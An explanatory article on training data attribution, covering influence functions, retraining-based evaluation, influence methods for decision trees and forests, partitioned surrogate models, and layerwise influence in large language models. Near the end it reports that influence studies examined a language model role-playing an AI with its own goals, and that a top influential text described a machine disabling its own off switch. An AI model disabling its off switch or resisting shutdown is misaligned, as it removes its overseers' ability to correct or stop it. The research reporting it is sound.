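# Tracing the influence of training data through a model's components to estimate the effect of removing it

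## What it means to estimate the effect of removing training data

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that connects what a trained model does to the examples it learned from. Its central question is how the model's output would differ if some of those examples had been missing. Retraining the model without them would answer this, but doing so for every question is impractical with a large model, so researchers estimate the answer instead. Many of their methods trace the influence of the data through the model's components. An output depends on particular rules, layers or neurons, and those depend on the training data, so tracing these dependencies may show which examples matter and where in the model they matter.

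### A model and its parts

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line has two parameters, while GPT-2 small, a modest language model used in much of this research, has 124 million. A training example is one record, image or text sequence used to set the parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's output on an example is from the right answer, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. Training does this using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Training a neural network takes thousands of these steps, usually with a small batch of examples at each one.

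A component is any identifiable part of the model, such as a rule, a neuron, a layer, or an attention head (a unit in a language model that moves information between positions in a text). Some models divide the possible inputs into regions, called partitions, and apply one rule or simple formula in each. For example, a loan model with one rule for applicants earning under £20,000 and another for everyone else has two partitions.

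In this literature, "feature" can mean an input variable, such as a patient's age, or a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French. Internal features often don't correspond to single neurons, so researchers find them by training a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the model's activations (the numbers its neurons produce for a given input) as a few active features from a large learned set.

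Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its activations with something uninformative such as their average, and then running the model again with everything else unchanged. Because ablation involves no retraining, it takes little compute, but it is also different from removing training data.

### The removal effect

Pick one number to measure, for instance a model's loss on a test sentence. The removal effect of a training example is that number for a model retrained without the example, minus the same number for the model trained on everything. For a group of examples, one removes the whole group and retrains once. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, call this the leave-T-out effect, where T is the group. (Some papers subtract in the other order, which flips the sign.)

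The effect of removing a group of documents can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one. Suppose two documents state the same fact and a model needs only one of them to learn it. Removing either document alone changes nothing, but removing both prevents the model from learning the fact. If a question instead requires two facts from two different documents, removing either one causes the full loss, so the two separate effects add up to twice the real loss. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, build controlled reasoning tasks from these redundant and complementary groups, and models that assign each group a fixed contribution predict the outcomes of these tasks poorly.

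Measuring removal effects by retraining quickly becomes impractical. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a compressed method for estimating these effects, includes an experiment that retrains GPT-2 small after removing data from a set of only 1,024 training sequences. The experiment removes 50 of those sequences, one at a time, and uses 50 random seeds for each removal. Together with the 50 models trained on the full data, that came to 2,550 training runs. Doing the same for all 1,024 sequences would take 51,250 runs, and this is a tiny dataset by current standards. Testing every possible group of data would be even less practical, since just 24 blocks have about 16.8 million possible subsets.

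Training is partly random. A seed fixes the starting values of the parameters and the order in which the examples arrive, so different seeds give different models from identical data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes removal as shifting a distribution of possible models. If one retrains once without an example and the output changes, the removal may not have caused the change. One can average over many seeds, or hold the seed fixed and study one particular model, as *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does.

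Even with the seed fixed, removing data can change other parts of training and make the comparison unfair. The *LoRIF* experiment keeps later batches unchanged by leaving the removed sequence's place empty, so its batch has seven examples instead of eight. If training makes a set number of passes through the data, removing a quarter of the data also removes about a quarter of the training steps, so part of the measured effect comes from shorter training.

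### Three different questions

Suppose a bank's model refuses somebody a loan. We could ask which parts of the application drove the refusal (feature attribution), which past customers in the training data drove it (data attribution), or what the model would have decided with a certain neuron switched off (component attribution). Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), who use these terms in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that all three rely on the same few techniques (perturbing something, taking a gradient, fitting a linear approximation), which is probably one reason people confuse them. Only data attribution concerns training, since the other two examine a finished model while it runs.

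*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses estimates of influence to trace a classifier's errors to its training data. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to predict hospital readmission from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, each described by 127 features. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. The learned coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang estimated the influence of each training example on the prediction for a misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as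 the next example.

Coefficient size may be a crude way to judge input features, and a better method, applied to that one child, might have flagged the age marker. It would still not have identified the four patients or shown that the problem was having only four of them.

Ablating a component and removing training data can have different effects, even in a model with one parameter. Suppose the parameter is the mean of four training examples (2, 4, 4 and 10), so the model outputs 5. Setting the parameter to zero changes the output to 0, regardless of which numbers produced the 5. Removing one training example changes the output to 6, 5.33 or 3.33, depending on the example. In a large network, retraining may also let the network learn the same ability from other examples or in other neurons, which ablation does not allow. A component can therefore be essential to an output even when no single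 training example is.

The training examples that most resemble an input may not be the ones that most affect the model's output on it. Koh and Liang trained two image classifiers on the same dog and fish pictures and compared them on a test image of a fish that both classified correctly. For a support vector machine, a training image's influence fell with its distance in pixels from the test image. For a classifier built on a neural network, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. *LoRIF* reports something similar for a language model with seven billion parameters. Retrieving examples by the similarity of their internal representations gave texts that an AI judge rated as more relevant than those from a gradient-based method (2.83 against 2.49 out of 5). But one extra training step on the texts retrieved by similarity did far less to raise the probability of the target output,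 with a score of 0.144 against 0.546.

### The influence function

An influence function uses gradients and curvature to estimate the effect of removing a training example z, without retraining the model. It treats removal as smoothly reducing the weight of z to zero. It calculates how the parameters respond to a tiny reduction in that weight, then extrapolates to zero weight.

Write R(θ) for the average loss over n training examples at parameters θ, and θ̂ for the trained parameters, where R is lowest and its gradient is therefore zero. Now add a small multiple ε of the loss on z, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ). Setting ε = −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. The minimum moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient has to be zero again:

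∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε·∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If Δ is small, the first term is roughly H·Δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient builds up as the parameters move away from the minimum. The second term is roughly ε·g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z at the old parameters. So H·Δ + ε·g ≈ 0, and therefore

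Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹g, which for removal (ε = −1/n) becomes Δ ≈ (1/n)·H⁻¹g.

Multiplying the estimated parameter change by the gradient of an output f gives the estimated effect of removal on that output, (1/n)·∇f·H⁻¹g. An example scores high if its gradient g is large, the loss on the rest of the data rises little when the parameters move in that direction, and the output is sensitive to that movement.

The mean of 2, 4, 4 and 10 fits this scheme because it is the value of θ that minimises the average of the losses ½(θ − x)² over the four numbers. At the mean, θ̂ = 5, the gradient of the loss for 10 is 5 − 10 = −5. The second derivative of every loss is 1, so H = 1. With n = 4, the estimated effect of removing the 10 is −5/4 = −1.25. The mean of the remaining numbers is 3.33, so the real change is −1.67, and the estimate has the right sign and three quarters of the right size.

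The estimate is a quarter too small because the derivation dropped a term. Removing an example removes both its gradient and its contribution to the curvature of the loss. Only three of the four numbers remain after the removal, so the formula should divide by three instead of four. Restoring the dropped term gives (1 − ¼)·Δ = −5/4, so Δ = −5/3 ≈ −1.67, which is the exact change in the mean.

Rubinstein and Hopkins base their correction on this. For simple models such as logistic regression, they multiply each example's influence by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, its share of the curvature in its own direction. Here h = ¼ and the factor is 4/3. With a thousand numbers instead of four, h would be 0.001 and the correction would be negligible. But leverage grows with the number of parameters. In ordinary linear regression, the examples' leverages add up to the number of parameters,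 so their average is parameters divided by examples, and a model with nearly as many parameters as examples has leverages near 1. In tests on image, text and audio data that removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, the plain influence function typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version tracked it closely. However, these tests used logistic regressions on fixed inputs, where retraining has a single solution. Strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) also closed the gap, because it adds curvature that remains when data is removed.

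Neither version handles groups properly. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the usual practice as adding up the individual influences, which assumes that examples contribute independently. Removing both the 2 and the 10 from the four numbers lowers the mean from 5 to 4, a change of −1. The plain estimates add up to −1.25 + 0.75 = −0.5. Even the exact single effects, −1.67 and +1, add up to only −0.67, because each is calculated with the other number still present. Adding does make it easy to find the most influential group of a given size, by taking the examples with the highest scores. But this rule counts near-duplicates repeatedly, according to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026).

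Statisticians developed this idea in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points with an outsized effect on a regression, often with a few dozen points and a handful of parameters. Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017, where the main obstacle was the size of the Hessian, H. For GPT-2 small, H would have about 15 million billion entries, making it too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix by computing only the product of H⁻¹ with the test example's gradient. They do this through repeated multiplications that each take about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, then reuse the result for every training example.

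The other obstacle is that the derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a model at its minimum, and neural networks satisfy neither condition. The usual fix, called damping, is to add a constant to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists and is numerically stable. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also describes replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature. Later methods often compute influence within single layers or other components, partly to keep these matrices manageable.

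### Testing an estimate against retraining

Researchers check such estimates in two main ways. The direct way is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing a single example, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change with the predicted one. Koh and Liang did this with handwritten digits. For logistic regression, the predicted and actual changes matched closely on the 500 examples with the largest estimated influence. For a small convolutional network (a type common in image recognition), the correlation was 0.86. That result is encouraging but easy to read too much into, because the network had only 2,616 parameters and the test covered only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence. Each retraining also began from the already trained parameters, so the test did not include the randomness of training from scratch.

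The *LoRIF* experiment is a harder version of the test that uses a language model, removes randomly chosen examples and averages over 50 seeds. For each of 487 test passages, it ranks the 50 removed sequences by predicted effect and by actual effect. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.36 for an older influence method and 0.40 for LoRIF. Both are clearly better than chance, but neither method is close to reliably predicting the effect of a particular sequence.

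The more common test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, train models on each subset, and record their output on a test example. The attribution method predicts the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. Here, an example's score estimates the effect of including it, which is the estimated removal effect with the sign reversed. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over many test examples. An LDS of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means that its ranking is no better than chance. Park and colleagues estimate that the test requires 100 to 500 trained models, which takes a lot of computation, but the same models can be used for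 every test example and every method. Scores fitted directly to the outputs of retrained models do very well on the LDS, but fitting them can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

In the example with four numbers, there are six ways to keep two of them. The influence estimates put the six resulting means in perfect order, so the LDS is 1, yet every predicted change is exactly half the true one. The LDS measures ordering, which is enough to choose among datasets but not to predict how far an output will move. It also tests the removal of large random chunks, and a method can do well at that but poorly on a single example or a group of near-duplicates.

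Variation between random seeds also lowers the score. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared the variance of outputs between seeds with the variance between subsets. The typical ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, and 0.39 for GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. If the ratio is λ and each subset is trained with R seeds, the measured correlation is divided by √(1 + λ/R), exactly for ordinary correlation and approximately for rank correlation. With the usual five seeds, a perfect method would score only about 0.77 on the image task and about 0.96 on the text task. Vary and colleagues' own influence-function baseline, averaged over ten models, scored 0.464 on the text task. Correcting for seed noise would raise that only to about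 0.48, so most of the shortfall comes from the estimates themselves.

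## Models divided into rules and partitions

Tracing an output to training data is easiest when a model applies a separate formula in each partition and each formula depends only on the training examples in that partition. Suppose a bank fits a separate linear formula to past customers on each side of the loan model's £20,000 income boundary, then scores an applicant who earns £15,000. The applicant's income determines which formula produces the score. Each input feature contributes its coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature. Only customers who earned under £20,000 affected these coefficients, so removing any other customer leaves the score unchanged if the boundary stays fixed.

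The effect of removing an example can also be easy to calculate within a partition. If the partition's formula is just the average ȳ of its m training examples, removing one with value y changes the average by exactly (ȳ − y)/(m − 1). The same gap between y and ȳ therefore moves the average about 50 times as far in a partition of 20 examples as in one of 1,000. One can also count how often inputs land in each partition, or refit one partition's formula and leave the rest alone.

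### From an output to its input features

UMNAI's *Method for detecting and mitigating bias and weakness in artificial intelligence training*, a patent from a Maltese company, describes neural networks with this structure. Its running example has two input features, x and y, and four partitions. One covers x up to 10 and another covers x between 10 and 20, while the region above 20 splits in two at y = 15. For x ≤ 10, the output is

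Sigmoid(β₀ + β₁x + β₂y + β₃xy),

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other partitions have their own coefficients and sometimes different terms, such as x² and y².

For example, if the input is x = 4, y = 3 and the four coefficients are −1, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, then x contributes 2, y contributes −1.2 and the product xy contributes 1.2. Adding the constant, −1, gives a total of 1, so the output is Sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. The three contributions are the feature attributions, and they are exact because they are terms of the formula that produced the output.

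*XAI and XNN Conversion* (Dalli and Pirrone, 2022), a related UMNAI patent, shows how to build these rules into a network. Its conditional network checks the IF-conditions and outputs 1 for a partition whose conditions hold and 0 for the others. Its prediction network computes the value of every partition's formula. The network then multiplies each value by its 1 or 0, so only the selected formula's value reaches the output. If the conditions of several partitions hold, a ranking function chooses between them.

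For images, the formulas usually use features from convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, and pooling layers, which shrink the result, rather than the pixels themselves. For these models UMNAI proposes a "backmap", a reverse index from the output through the layers to the original input. Some steps are easy to reverse. For example, if a pooling layer keeps the largest number in each small patch, reversing it only requires a record of that number's original position.

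A backmap traces an output only as far as the input features. It can show that one corner of a photograph drove the output, but not which training photographs led the model to give that corner so much weight. Identifying those photographs requires a record of which training examples were used to fit each partition's formula, and a way to work out what each example contributed to the coefficients.

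Even this record may not be enough, because UMNAI's method can start from an existing black-box model. In the procedure that Dalli and Pirrone outline, the developer perturbs the training data, collects the black box's predictions on the perturbed points and divides the points into partitions. Within each partition, the developer perturbs the points again, collects more predictions and fits a linear formula to them. Each formula is therefore fitted largely to synthetic examples that the black box has labeled. Removing a real training example would remove its perturbed copies, but it would also change the black box and therefore the labels of all the other points. Measuring the effect of those label changes requires retraining the black box or estimating the result of retraining it.

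The patents' account of partitions and attributions consists of formulas, diagrams and possible variations. It contains no experiment comparing the attributions with the results of retraining, so it is best read as a description of a method.

### A partitioned copy of a black-box model

*PALM* (Partition Aware Local Model; Krishnan and Wu, 2017) also approximates a black-box model with a partitioned one, but does so to find training examples. It is meant for a developer who sees a wrong prediction and wants to know which part of the training data to inspect. The developer gets a small decision tree that sends each input to one of k sub-models. In the paper's example, a model that detects insurance fraud might have one sub-model for claims above $10,000, another for smaller claims where the driver was at fault, and a third for everything else. The sub-models can be as complex as the original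 network, but the tree may use only features that the developer has marked as understandable.

PALM first runs the original model on all its training data and collects the predictions. It then starts k sub-models with random parameters and alternates between two steps. It weights each training example towards the sub-models that best reproduce the original model's prediction on it, then adjusts each sub-model by gradient steps using those weights. This resembles k-means clustering, except that each cluster is a group of examples that one sub-model can predict well. When the process converges, PALM assigns each example to its best sub-model and trains the decision tree to predict these assignments. A developer can then follow a mispredicted input down the tree and retrieve all the training examples in the same partition.

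Krishnan and Wu tested PALM on a network that sorts films into horror and comedy, using 506,244 film descriptions, and on one that detects disallowed corporate payments to medical researchers. For a mispredicted test example, they selected a subset of the training data, randomly flipped 25% of the labels outside that subset, and retrained the network. The prediction should stay the same if the subset contains the data behind it. It changed about 25% of the time when they chose the subset at random, up to 5% of the time with nearest neighbours or clustering, and at most 1% of the time with PALM. A PALM query took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 7 to 12 seconds for a nearest-neighbour search on compressed data.

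This is good evidence that the examples outside the partition mattered little to those predictions. But it doesn't rank the examples inside the partition, and with ten equal partitions, each would hold about 40,000 of the films used for training. The experiment also corrupted labels rather than deleting examples, and the two can affect a model differently.

A sub-model may reproduce the original model poorly, or the decision tree may send an input to the wrong sub-model because the understandable features don't capture the real division. Both errors lower the surrogate's agreement with the original, which stayed above 90% with 16 partitions but fell as the number of partitions grew. A single partition can copy the original almost perfectly but doesn't help the developer decide which data to inspect, so narrowing the search with many small partitions means accepting lower agreement.

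I think the more serious problem is that two models can give the same outputs and still depend on their training data differently. PALM's sub-models have separate parameters, while the original network has one set of parameters that every training example helped to adjust. Refitting a sub-model without an example therefore shows how removing it affects the surrogate, which may not match the effect on the network. Krishnan and Wu themselves warn that PALM and similar tools have "subtle failure modes" that arise from their assumptions and settings and could produce misleading explanations.

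### When removing an example moves a boundary

A decision tree is already divided into partitions, so it doesn't need a separate copy that might be unfaithful to the model. But the training data determines both the boundaries of the partitions and the values inside them, so removing an example can move a boundary.

Suppose a regression tree with one split is trained on four examples (x, y): (1, 0), (2, 4), (3, 10) and (4, 7). The tree predicts the average y on each side of the split, and training chooses the split with the smallest total squared error. Splitting after x = 1 gives an error of 18, splitting after x = 2 gives 12.5, and splitting after x = 3 gives about 50.7. Training therefore splits after x = 2, and the tree predicts 2 on the left and 8.5 on the right.

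If we remove (3, 10) and hold the split fixed, only the right side changes, because the removed example was there. If we refit the tree instead, the split after x = 1 has an error of 4.5 and the split after x = 2 has an error of 8, so the boundary moves.

| Prediction at | Full data | (3, 10) removed, split fixed | (3, 10) removed, tree refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
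| x = 3 | 8.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| x = 4 | 8.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

At x = 2, the fixed-split estimate of the effect of removing (3, 10) is zero, but the true effect is +3.5. A record of the examples in each partition would not show this effect, because (3, 10) was never in the same partition as x = 2. Removing any of the other three examples doesn't change how the remaining ones are divided, so the fixed split gives the right averages for those removals.

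An influence function doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we lower the weight of (3, 10) gradually from 1 to 0. The prediction at x = 2 stays at exactly 2 until the weight reaches about 0.33, where the split moves and the prediction jumps to about 6.1. It then drifts down to 5.5 as the weight falls to zero. An influence function extrapolates from the slope at the start, which is zero, so it estimates that removing the point would leave the prediction at 2.

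### Estimating effects with the trees held fixed

People rarely use a single tree. A random forest averages many trees trained independently, while gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the remaining errors. Boosted trees are among the strongest models for tabular data, but they make influence harder to trace. If removing an example changes the value of a leaf (a final partition) in the first tree, it changes the errors of every other example in that leaf. The second tree is trained on those errors and may put the examples in different leaves, so the change spreads further with each tree.

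*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) proposes two ways to follow this chain while holding every split fixed. LeafRefit deletes the example from its leaf in each tree and recalculates the leaf values in order. LeafInfluence computes an influence function for the leaf values. A small enough change in the example's weight does not alter the splits, so LeafInfluence gives a correct slope, but the one-split tree shows that such a slope can still poorly predict the effect of removing the example.

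Sharchilev and colleagues tested LeafRefit on a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided the training examples by whether removing them changed the structure of any tree, and sampled 2,000 from each group. They compared LeafRefit's ranking of the examples with the ranking from actual retraining, using a score that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect match. LeafRefit scored 1.00 for examples whose removal left the structure unchanged and 0.10 for the others. On the first group, a shortcut that ignored how changes spread scored only 0.38.

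Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, introduced a faster method called BoostIn. It looks at each tree in which the training example and the target input share a leaf. There it estimates how the training example affects the leaf's value and multiplies this by the sensitivity of the target's loss to the prediction at that stage of training. The total over all trees is the score. For squared error without regularisation, the effect of an example's weight on a leaf with m examples is proportional to

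(r − θ)/m,

where r is the error that the earlier trees left on the training example and θ is the leaf's value. An example therefore has a large effect if it differs from the rest of its leaf and the leaf is small. BoostIn ignores both moving splits and the spread of changes through other examples, and an example that never shares a leaf with the target gets a score of zero.

Despite these omissions, BoostIn did well when Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods on 22 datasets, using four popular implementations of boosting. For each of 100 test inputs, they removed the 0.1% to 2% of the training data that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained the model, and measured how much the loss on that input rose. LeafRefit ranked first on the 13 smaller datasets where it was practical to run, with BoostIn and LeafInfluence close behind. In another test, they ranked examples by their total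 influence on a validation set and removed up to half the training data. Removing the examples selected using BoostIn raised the loss on other test data 2.2 times as much as random removal did.

The methods differed far more in speed than in accuracy. BoostIn was more than 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence. Setting up LeafRefit and LeafInfluence took longer than retraining the model once for every training example, which they are meant to avoid. Sharchilev and colleagues had reported that their methods ran much faster than retraining, so this advantage seems to depend heavily on the implementation and dataset.

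Leave-one-out retraining correctly identifies the single most influential example, by definition. Surprisingly, when Brophy and colleagues used it to choose groups of examples, it did only slightly better than random. On average, removing its top two examples raised the loss by less than removing only the top one.

The one-split tree behaves the same way. Removing (3, 10) raises the prediction at x = 2 by 3.5, and removing (1, 0) raises it by 2. These are the two largest increases from removing a single example. But if we remove both, the tree separates the two remaining examples and predicts 4 at x = 2, a rise of only 2. Removing (3, 10) alone had a large effect because it merged x = 2 with the examples on its right, and that effect depended on which other examples were present.

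Brophy and colleagues conclude that keeping the tree structure fixed helps when choosing groups, because it filters out small structural changes that don't add up and favours training examples that share leaves with the target. Recalculating the scores after each removal improved all the methods, but leave-one-out still did worse than BoostIn and LeafRefit as the group grew. Leave-one-out results also correlated poorly with the scores from every other method in the comparison. I would therefore use BoostIn to find a set of examples worth removing, but I would not treat its scores as accurate estimates of the effect of removing them.

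### Updating the trees exactly

The alternative is to let the splits change but rebuild only the parts of the model that need it. Much of this work comes from machine unlearning, which aims to delete people's data from trained models without retraining them from scratch. The same tools can measure the effect of removing an example, by deleting it and comparing the model's outputs before and after.

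*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) introduces DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests, which are designed for deleting training examples. Every leaf keeps a list of its training examples, the record that a backmap lacks. Every decision node keeps the counts needed to score its current split and a random sample of alternative splits. To delete an example, DaRE follows it down each tree and updates the counts at each node. If another split now scores better, DaRE gathers the remaining examples from the leaves below that node and rebuilds the subtree. Otherwise it continues to the leaf, removes the example from the list and recalculates the leaf's value.

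Rebuilding takes the most computation near the top of a tree, where a node covers most of the data. DaRE can therefore choose the top splits at random. A random split needs replacing only if a deletion leaves one side of it empty, which is rare. Choosing splits this way loses some accuracy, but the lower levels of the tree mostly recover it.

Brophy and Lowd prove that deletion from a DaRE forest is exact. Because training is random, "exact" means that deletion produces each possible forest with the same probability as retraining from scratch on the remaining data. A rebuilt subtree may contain new random choices, so measuring small effects still requires averaging over several forests.

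In tests on 14 datasets, the version without random top splits deleted randomly chosen examples an average of 257 times as fast as full retraining (geometric mean), with a range of 6 to 12,232 times. Random splits at the top raised the average to between 366 and 1,272 times, depending on how much accuracy loss Brophy and Lowd allowed (from 0.1% to 1%). When they instead chose examples that forced a lot of rebuilding, the average without random splits fell to 52 times. The forests also need 6 to 26 times as much memory as an ordinary forest, counting the training data in both cases.

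Fast deletion could make leave-one-out attribution practical on datasets where repeated retraining would take too long. On a physics dataset with 11 million examples, retraining once took 1.3 hours, while DaRE deleted an example in 0.283 seconds on average. At those speeds, measuring the effect of removing each of ten million examples would take about 33 days with DaRE, plus the time needed to restore each example afterwards, compared with nearly 1,500 years with full retraining.

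*HedgeCut* (2021) introduces a faster method with tighter limits. During training, the method identifies the splits that can't change under a set number of deletions and prepares alternative subtrees for the others, so a deletion may only require switching subtrees. On five datasets, a deletion took around 100 microseconds, and accuracy was similar to that of ordinary random forests. However, *DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that HedgeCut supports removing only about 0.1% of the dataset. HedgeCut also doesn't need to store the training data, which helps with privacy but makes it less useful for tracing, because a user can delete a known example but has no lists from which to find the examples behind a prediction.

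Wang and colleagues' own method, DynFrs, speeds up deletion in two ways. First, it uses each training example in only a fraction q of the trees. Deleting an example then affects only those trees, and each has only a fraction q of the data, so retraining them takes about q² of the original work, or a hundredth when q = 0.1. Second, when a split has to change, DynFrs marks the subtree as out of date and later rebuilds only the paths that new inputs follow. Deletion was between 4,000 and 1.5 million times faster than full retraining, and predictions stayed exact because DynFrs repairs every path before using it.

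These exact methods all apply to random forests, where each tree can change without affecting the others. Boosting is harder because changing an early tree alters the targets for all later ones. Wang and colleagues describe OnlineBoosting, a 2023 method for deleting data from boosted trees, as approximate and unable to remove the influence of deleted data completely.

### Why neural networks are harder

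Wang and colleagues point to two properties that make trees easy to update. We know which part of a tree a deleted example affected, and each prediction uses only one path through the tree. They note that neural networks don't fully share either property, even though many divide their inputs into partitions and apply a linear formula in each.

The partitions come from a common type of unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any input to the network, each ReLU is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is only multiplying by fixed weights and adding, so the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Nearby inputs that switch on the same units use the same formula, and the formula changes at the boundaries where a unit switches on or off. We can therefore find the partition for any input and read off exact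 feature contributions, as with UMNAI's networks.

Finding the training examples behind a formula is difficult because a network can have far more partitions than training examples. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Not all of them can occur, but with ten input features and a single layer of 100 ReLUs, there can still be about 19 trillion partitions. Even with a million training examples, almost all of these would be empty. A new input would usually land in an empty partition, yet the network would still have a formula for it.

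That formula must come from examples elsewhere, because the partitions share their parameters. The network just described has only 1,201 parameters, which together define all of its trillions of formulas. A smaller case shows how the sharing works. Take a network with one input and the output

a·ReLU(x − 1) + b·ReLU(x − 2).

The slope is 0 below x = 1, a between 1 and 2, and a + b above 2. A training example at x = 5 helps to set a, so removing it can change the formula between 1 and 2, even though the example lies outside that range. In a real network the boundaries are also trained parameters, so removing the example may move them too.

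In a single training step, an example can directly affect a ReLU's weights only if the ReLU is on for that example. But each unit is on for many different examples, and the same example can switch a unit on early in training and off later. A list of the examples that activate a unit in the finished network would therefore leave out some that shaped it and would not show how much the others mattered. GPT-2 and many other language models don't even have exact linear partitions, because they use smooth functions instead of ReLUs and their attention heads multiply activations together.

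## Influence functions confined to one part of a network

An influence function can estimate how removing a training example would change the parameters of one component of a neural network, and how much that change would affect an output. This connects training data to the component without relying on a list of the examples that activated it.

### Splitting an influence score by layer

In the influence function's estimate, (1/n)·∇f·H⁻¹g, the gradients ∇f (for the output) and g (for the training example) have one entry per parameter, so each splits into one piece per layer. The curvature matrix H doesn't split so easily, because it also records how changing one layer alters the gradient in another. A block-diagonal approximation sets these cross-layer entries to zero. Each layer then has its own smaller matrix, and the estimate becomes a sum over layers:

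estimated effect ≈ (1/n)·Σ ∇f_ℓ·(G_ℓ + λI)⁻¹g_ℓ

Here ∇f_ℓ and g_ℓ are the parts of the two gradients for layer ℓ. G_ℓ is the layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which replaces H, and λI is the damping. Each term estimates the effect of removing the example if only layer ℓ's parameters could change.

A layerwise score misses influence that arises because layers respond together. Suppose a network has two layers with one parameter each, and the curvature is 2 within each layer and 1 between them. The output is sensitive only to the first parameter, so ∇f = (1, 0), and the training example's loss is sensitive only to the second, so g = (0, 1). Ignoring damping, both layer terms are zero, and so is their sum. But with the full matrix, ∇f·H⁻¹g is −1/3, because the first parameter shifts to compensate when the second one moves.

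Even a single layer's block can be too large to store. One weight matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, or about 2.4 million weights, so its block would have 5.6 trillion entries. The usual solution is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). The gradient for a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the gradient arriving at its output. If these two quantities are independent, the whole block can be computed from two much smaller matrices, one describing the inputs (768 × 768) and one describing the output gradients (3,072 × 3,072), with about 10 million entries in total. Since the two quantities are only roughly independent, EK-FAC takes just the main directions of curvature from these matrices and measures the curvature along each direction from the model's gradients on real text.

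In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the largest model in earlier work. In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the repeated multiplications that Koh and Liang had used. It was also orders of magnitude faster for explaining several outputs, because the curvature needs fitting only once per model.

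The search still requires a gradient for every candidate training sequence, and calculating these for the whole corpus would take as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched only part of the corpus, usually at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also compressed the gradients of the outputs they wanted to explain, so that they could hold hundreds in memory, compute each training gradient once, and compare it with all of them.

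### Which layers carried the influence

Grosse and colleagues estimated how much an extra copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of each completion given its prompt. In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence was spread almost evenly from the lower layers to the upper ones when averaged over 50 prompts and the 500 most influential sequences for each.

The layers where influence was concentrated varied by prompt. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple factual completions and memorised quotations, such as a line of Tolstoy, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. When the model played the part of an AI with its own goals, influence was also mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest layers. An 810-million-parameter model showed roughly the same pattern, but less consistently.

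Restricting the calculation to a third of the layers changed which texts ranked highest. One prompt began "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion was "the Consumer Price Index". With the upper or lower layers, the top text was a passage about that index. With the middle layers, it was a list of economic indicators (trade deficit, personal income, consumer confidence) that didn't contain the phrase. For a role-playing prompt about superintelligence, the top text was a management text about organisations that "survive and thrive" with the upper layers, and an essay on why a machine told to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch with the middle layers.

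These results cover only the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues held the attention heads and embeddings fixed, so the results leave out any influence through those parts. They also excluded sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They could not tell whether the influence of these sequences was real or an error. The claim that middle layers carry more abstract influence is based largely on reading the top sequences for a few prompts, and nobody retrained the models to check it.

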